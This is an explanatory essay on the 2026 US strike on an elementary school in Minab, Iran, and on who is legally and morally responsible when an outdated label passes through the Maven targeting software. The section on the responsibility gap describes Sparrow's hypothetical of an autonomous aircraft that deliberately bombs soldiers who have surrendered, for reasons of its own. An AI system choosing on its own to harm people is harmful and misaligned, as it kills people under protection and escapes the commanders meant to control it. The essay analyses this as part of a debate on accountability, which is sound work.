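On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. Nine months later, the Pentagon had apparently not published its investigation, and no public record showed that anyone had faced discipline or charges.

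### How the school became a target

The most detailed account comes from officials involved in that investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. In *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), they describe many small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

The earliest failure was years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building as part of the military base it had once belonged to. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database behind US targeting.

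In late February the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy was a priority for Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters in charge of the war. The Minab site went into Maven under its old label and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials said Maven had cut much of the work on the target list from hours to minutes.

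Specialists in civilian harm did not review the site. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and planners chose not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have saved the school.

Accounts differ on whether anyone received a warning. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, but could not explain why. CNN's sources said that the targeting software did contain such alerts and that officials ignored them. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program or only some of the staff saw them. The difference matters because a person who dismissed a warning is more to blame than one who never saw it.

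### Two investigations

The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found in March that US forces were probably responsible. A fuller investigation followed under Army Regulation 15-6, which lets a commander order an inquiry into the facts. A general from outside the chain of command of those involved leads it, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The House committee's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report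 within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline because it decides when the report is complete.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

The other investigation came from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. In September they reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, not collateral damage from an attack on the nearby compound, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In the same report, they accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for its crackdown on protesters.

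The experts found that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says, as Bloomberg's account does not, that the United States had reportedly relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners had looked at the site for a reason other than its old label, which makes their failure to notice a school harder to explain.

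The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

### What is known about AI's part

Early accounts played down the role of technology. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, the internal US inquiry attributed the mistake to "human error" and denied that the technology had caused it. By September, officials cited by Bloomberg were listing overreliance on the AI in Maven among the causes. These explanations are compatible because the wrong label was older than Maven, while the software may have moved it quickly onto a list that people trusted too much.

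Nobody has publicly established whether Claude processed the Minab record. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo considered it unlikely that Claude was the main cause, but Bo wrote in March and relied on press reports on the preliminary inquiry. More than 40 senators asked Hegseth that month whether the military had used AI tools to choose the target. They had received no substantive answer by July, according to Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*.

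Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company does not know "exactly how these models were used" either and has no access to such information. *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, by Manson and Chang, reports that he nevertheless said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He seems to have inferred this from the belief that a person made the final decision. Software that helps prepare a strike for a person's approval crosses neither of Anthropic's two red lines.

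Amodei said the strike illustrated why a person must make the final decision. He also believes a person did make it in this case, and if so, having a person decide was not enough to save the school.

A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, though that does not prove Palantir had a duty to build it earlier.

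### Criminal liability

A strike can violate the law of war without anyone having committed a crime. In one case, a building's label was about ten years out of date, even though its playground was visible in commercial satellite images. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets. The United States interprets the duty to aim only at military targets leniently, and considers an attack lawful if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military.

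A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about what qualifies. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally". Just Security argued that a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of intent. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, argues that recklessness may be enough. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. US military law generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, so the same evidence might support a conviction in an international court but not in an American one.

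Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Bo, of the Asser Institute, thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that the staff could hardly claim they had not accepted such a risk. CNN later reported that alerts were ignored, which could strengthen that argument, depending on what the alerts showed. An officer who dismissed a warning specifically about this building took a risk with it. If nearly every record on the list carried the same warning, dismissing it would be weaker evidence of what the officer knew and would reflect more on the commanders who accepted such a list.

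A more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US troops. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and was at least negligent in failing to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the accused intended to hit a school. An officer who was required to confirm that the target data was current and failed to do so could be guilty.

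This charge also has limits. Just Security notes that it applies only to uniformed personnel, which would exclude a civilian analyst or a Palantir engineer. It also requires a failure by a particular person. An officer who had good reason to think Maven checked the dates could argue that nobody had told them it was their job.

Earlier cases suggest that criminal charges are unlikely. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none, arguing that the term "war crimes" is usually reserved for intentional acts.

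### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates under his or her effective control, but only if the commander knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to prevent them or to have them investigated and punished. Just Security describes the required knowledge as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but the Rome Statute applies that stricter test to civilian superiors. Under the statute, a military commander can be liable if he or she "should have known" about the crimes in the circumstances.

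Command responsibility is difficult to apply to Minab because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, however badly the headquarters worked. If the investigation shows that a subordinate acted criminally, superiors who take no action could become liable for that failure.

Commanders also have their own duties. Kumar points out that the duty to gather information before an attack can extend to senior leaders, because only they can order regular updates of satellite images or provide enough staff. Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection and the administration's demand for a huge first strike could be relevant here. But a policy that makes mistakes more likely is not automatically a crime, and a prosecutor would need evidence that the person responsible understood the risk.

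Such a case may never reach a court. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory, but that would expose Iranian officials to prosecution too. In an American court-martial, prosecutors would probably have to rely on dereliction of duty again, because the military code has no general offense of command responsibility.

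### The state's responsibility

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, even if nobody identifies a guilty officer or establishes whether the wrong label came from an analyst, a database or a language model. If the strike violated the law of war, the United States owes full reparation, which can include compensation and rehabilitation for the victims. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN experts called for full compensation and for independent investigations that hold those responsible to account.

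AI changes state responsibility less than it changes the other forms of responsibility, but victims have little power to enforce it. International courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and US law bars most claims against the government over combat or over injuries abroad. Kumar notes that the United States has usually offered condolence payments, without admitting wrongdoing or trying to compensate for the full loss.

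Compensation is still possible, as the USS Vincennes case shows. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the airliner the ship had shot down. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Iran had based its case on three treaties. The United States has since withdrawn from one of them, a 1955 friendship treaty, and the other two cover only civil aviation. So the families in Minab would need a new agreement between the two governments or a voluntary payment.

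### Suing the supplier

Families might instead sue the company that built the software. Ordinarily, the victim of a defective machine can claim damages from its manufacturer, but military suppliers have a special defense that comes from a lawsuit over a helicopter accident.

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward and water pressure kept it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law can protect a contractor from such claims. Officials who choose a military design weigh safety against other needs, such as combat performance. If contractors had to pay damages for those choices, they would pass the cost on to the government.

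The defense has three conditions, which the table applies to software that ranks targets.

| Condition | What would help the supplier | What would hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved reasonably precise specifications | Officials decided how the software should treat old records | Officials asked for a target list and left the details to the company |
| The product met those specifications | The screen shows record dates, as required | The software leaves out dates it was supposed to show |
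| The supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not | The company explained that the software repeats outdated labels | The company had seen this happen and kept quiet |

Whether Maven meets the first condition would depend on contract documents that are mostly secret. Vague requirements can therefore be a problem for contractors as well as testers. In GAO's survey, the requirements for four projects reflected none of the Pentagon's tenets. A contractor on one of those projects could find it hard to prove that the government had approved the design choice that caused the harm.

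A developer such as Anthropic would face a different problem, because the government does not specify a language model's weights and the developer often sells much the same model to civilian customers. Some courts have refused the defense to makers of ordinary commercial products because the military merely bought what was already on the market. The developer could answer that the Pentagon tested and accepted the model for a particular job, but acceptance may not count as approving a precise design. The third condition gives developers a good reason to disclose known weaknesses in writing.

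A court would probably dismiss a claim over a wartime strike before reaching these questions. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that built the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that Congress did not want American courts to apply ordinary negligence rules to combat, and that this protects weapons makers too. How far this protection extends to other contractors remains disputed. *Boyle* is more likely to govern cases outside combat, such as those about soldiers injured in training.

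The families would also have to prove that a defect in the software caused the strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. Palantir's new checking function would not help the families much, because US courts generally do not accept a later improvement as proof that the original product was defective. A claim against Anthropic would be even weaker unless someone showed that the military had used Claude on this target.

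### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI can leave nobody to blame even if courts are open and all the evidence is public. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the operator for its use, but a machine that keeps learning after delivery may behave in ways that neither could have foreseen.

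For example, targeting software might adjust itself whenever an analyst corrects it. After thousands of reasonable corrections in a region full of weapons depots, it starts to treat any building with trucks and crates outside as an ammunition store. No engineer wrote that rule, and no analyst intended it. On Matthias's view, it would be unfair to blame any of them for the harm to the clinic, and society must either give up such machines or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

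Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft recognizes the surrender and attacks for reasons of its own, so the attack is not a malfunction. The programmers may have warned the military that the system could make such choices. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose this attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death.

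Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that makes its own choices, and the public evidence does not suggest that one did so at Minab. People labeled the building, left the label in place and approved the strike. The lack of accountability there comes from secrecy, weak courts and a failure spread over many offices. A responsibility gap in Matthias's sense would require evidence that the software did something its makers and users could not reasonably have anticipated, and they could easily have anticipated that it would repeat the contents of an old database.

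### Operators who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite injustice, in which the wrong person takes the blame. She argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it.

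One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was closed and made the accident worse. Many accounts emphasized their errors, although the design of the control room had misled them.

The 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In a military example, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer in 2003, even though the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

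Something similar could happen with Minab. If the final report blames "human error", the blame would probably fall on the officer who turned the old record into coordinates, even though that officer did not separate the databases, dismiss the civilian harm team or set the timetable. But Elish's argument does not excuse everyone involved. An officer who ignored a specific warning, despite having the time and authority to act on it, would deserve some of the blame.

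### Replies to the gap argument

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Their simplest reply is that using an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it might attack surrendering soldiers is responsible for taking that risk, much as someone who lets a dangerous dog off its leash is responsible for the bite. Sparrow considered this reply and objected that it makes the commander answer for choices the machine made. The objection has some force if the risk was small and the weapon useful, but little if testers had warned of exactly that behavior.

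Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued instead, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), that responsibility for military robots should be assigned as it is for bridges. Engineers cannot build a bridge that will never fail, so society decides how much risk to tolerate. If a bridge meets a reasonable standard and still collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame, and people accept this. If the standard was too low, the people who set it are responsible, and if the bridge did not meet the standard, the builders are.

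This works only if someone has set a standard. Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate, so an official can call any mistake an acceptable accident afterwards. The bridge comparison also leaves out who bears the risk. Unlike people who drive over a bridge, the children in Minab did not benefit from what put them at risk and could not vote for stricter standards.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that responsibility covers several practices, not all of which need a culprit who was in full control. People can demand an explanation, repairs or a change of behavior. The Pentagon has not yet publicly explained what happened, but on this view it can owe the families an explanation even if no officer deserves prison.

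These replies are convincing for today's decision-support systems, where people choose the data, the settings and the targets, but less convincing for a future weapon that learns during a campaign and chooses its own targets, especially if it meets every reasonable standard before the campaign.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

The military could make it harder for people to blame each other by deciding who is responsible for what before it uses a system. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a strong version of this, in which a senior person formally agrees to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does, including things nobody could foresee. If nobody agrees, they argued, the military should not use the weapon.

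This would give a general a strong reason to read the test results. It could also lead someone to volunteer for a role in which they are punished for a failure they could not have prevented. The risk is smaller if that person is senior enough to delay or cancel the weapon, and if the penalty is losing a command rather than prison. Criminal courts generally require personal fault, which a signature cannot establish.

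Responsibility for individual checks is easier to assign fairly, because each person answers for something they control. The table shows how that could have worked at Minab. The middle column relies on accounts from Palantir and from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and CNN.

| Task | What reportedly happened | A possible assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pass analysts' observations to the target database | A note from 2019 stayed in a separate system | A named intelligence official must accept or reject each note by a deadline |
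| Check that a record is current | Some staff expected Maven to do it, and Palantir says this was not its job | The contract states what the software checks, and a named officer checks the rest |
| Respond to a warning about old data | Officials ignored it | Anyone who dismisses a warning signs and gives a reason |
| Review the civilian surroundings | No specialist looked at the site | The commander signs for any strike that skips the review |

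Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that military users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the terms of its contract. Users therefore need to learn what the software does not check, because a contract clause alone is not enough.

Records make such assignments enforceable. Bo, of the Asser Institute, suggests keeping better logs of decisions, including on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Bo also argues that planners can choose which datasets feed the AI's recommendations and can have the software flag old data, so failing to configure these settings properly could itself violate the duty to take precautions. A useful log would therefore record who chose the settings as well as who approved the strike. The log from Minab, if one exists, could show whether anyone saw an alert and whether Claude handled the record.

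Compensation could be settled beforehand too. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no person acted with criminal intent. Families would not have to wait for a prosecutor to find a culprit. The rule would need to include decision-support systems, because one limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Minab, where people reportedly chose and approved the target. Governments would also have to agree to a court or fund that could order payment, which states at war have rarely been willing to do.

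Assigning blame can make it harder to learn from a mistake, since people who expect punishment have reason to keep quiet. To address this, the US military runs two investigations after aircraft accidents. One is meant to find the cause and protects what witnesses say in confidence, while the other gathers evidence that courts and disciplinary boards can use. The same division could work for targeting mistakes. Safety investigators could warn other commands about disconnected databases and misunderstood software without waiting for decisions about punishment.
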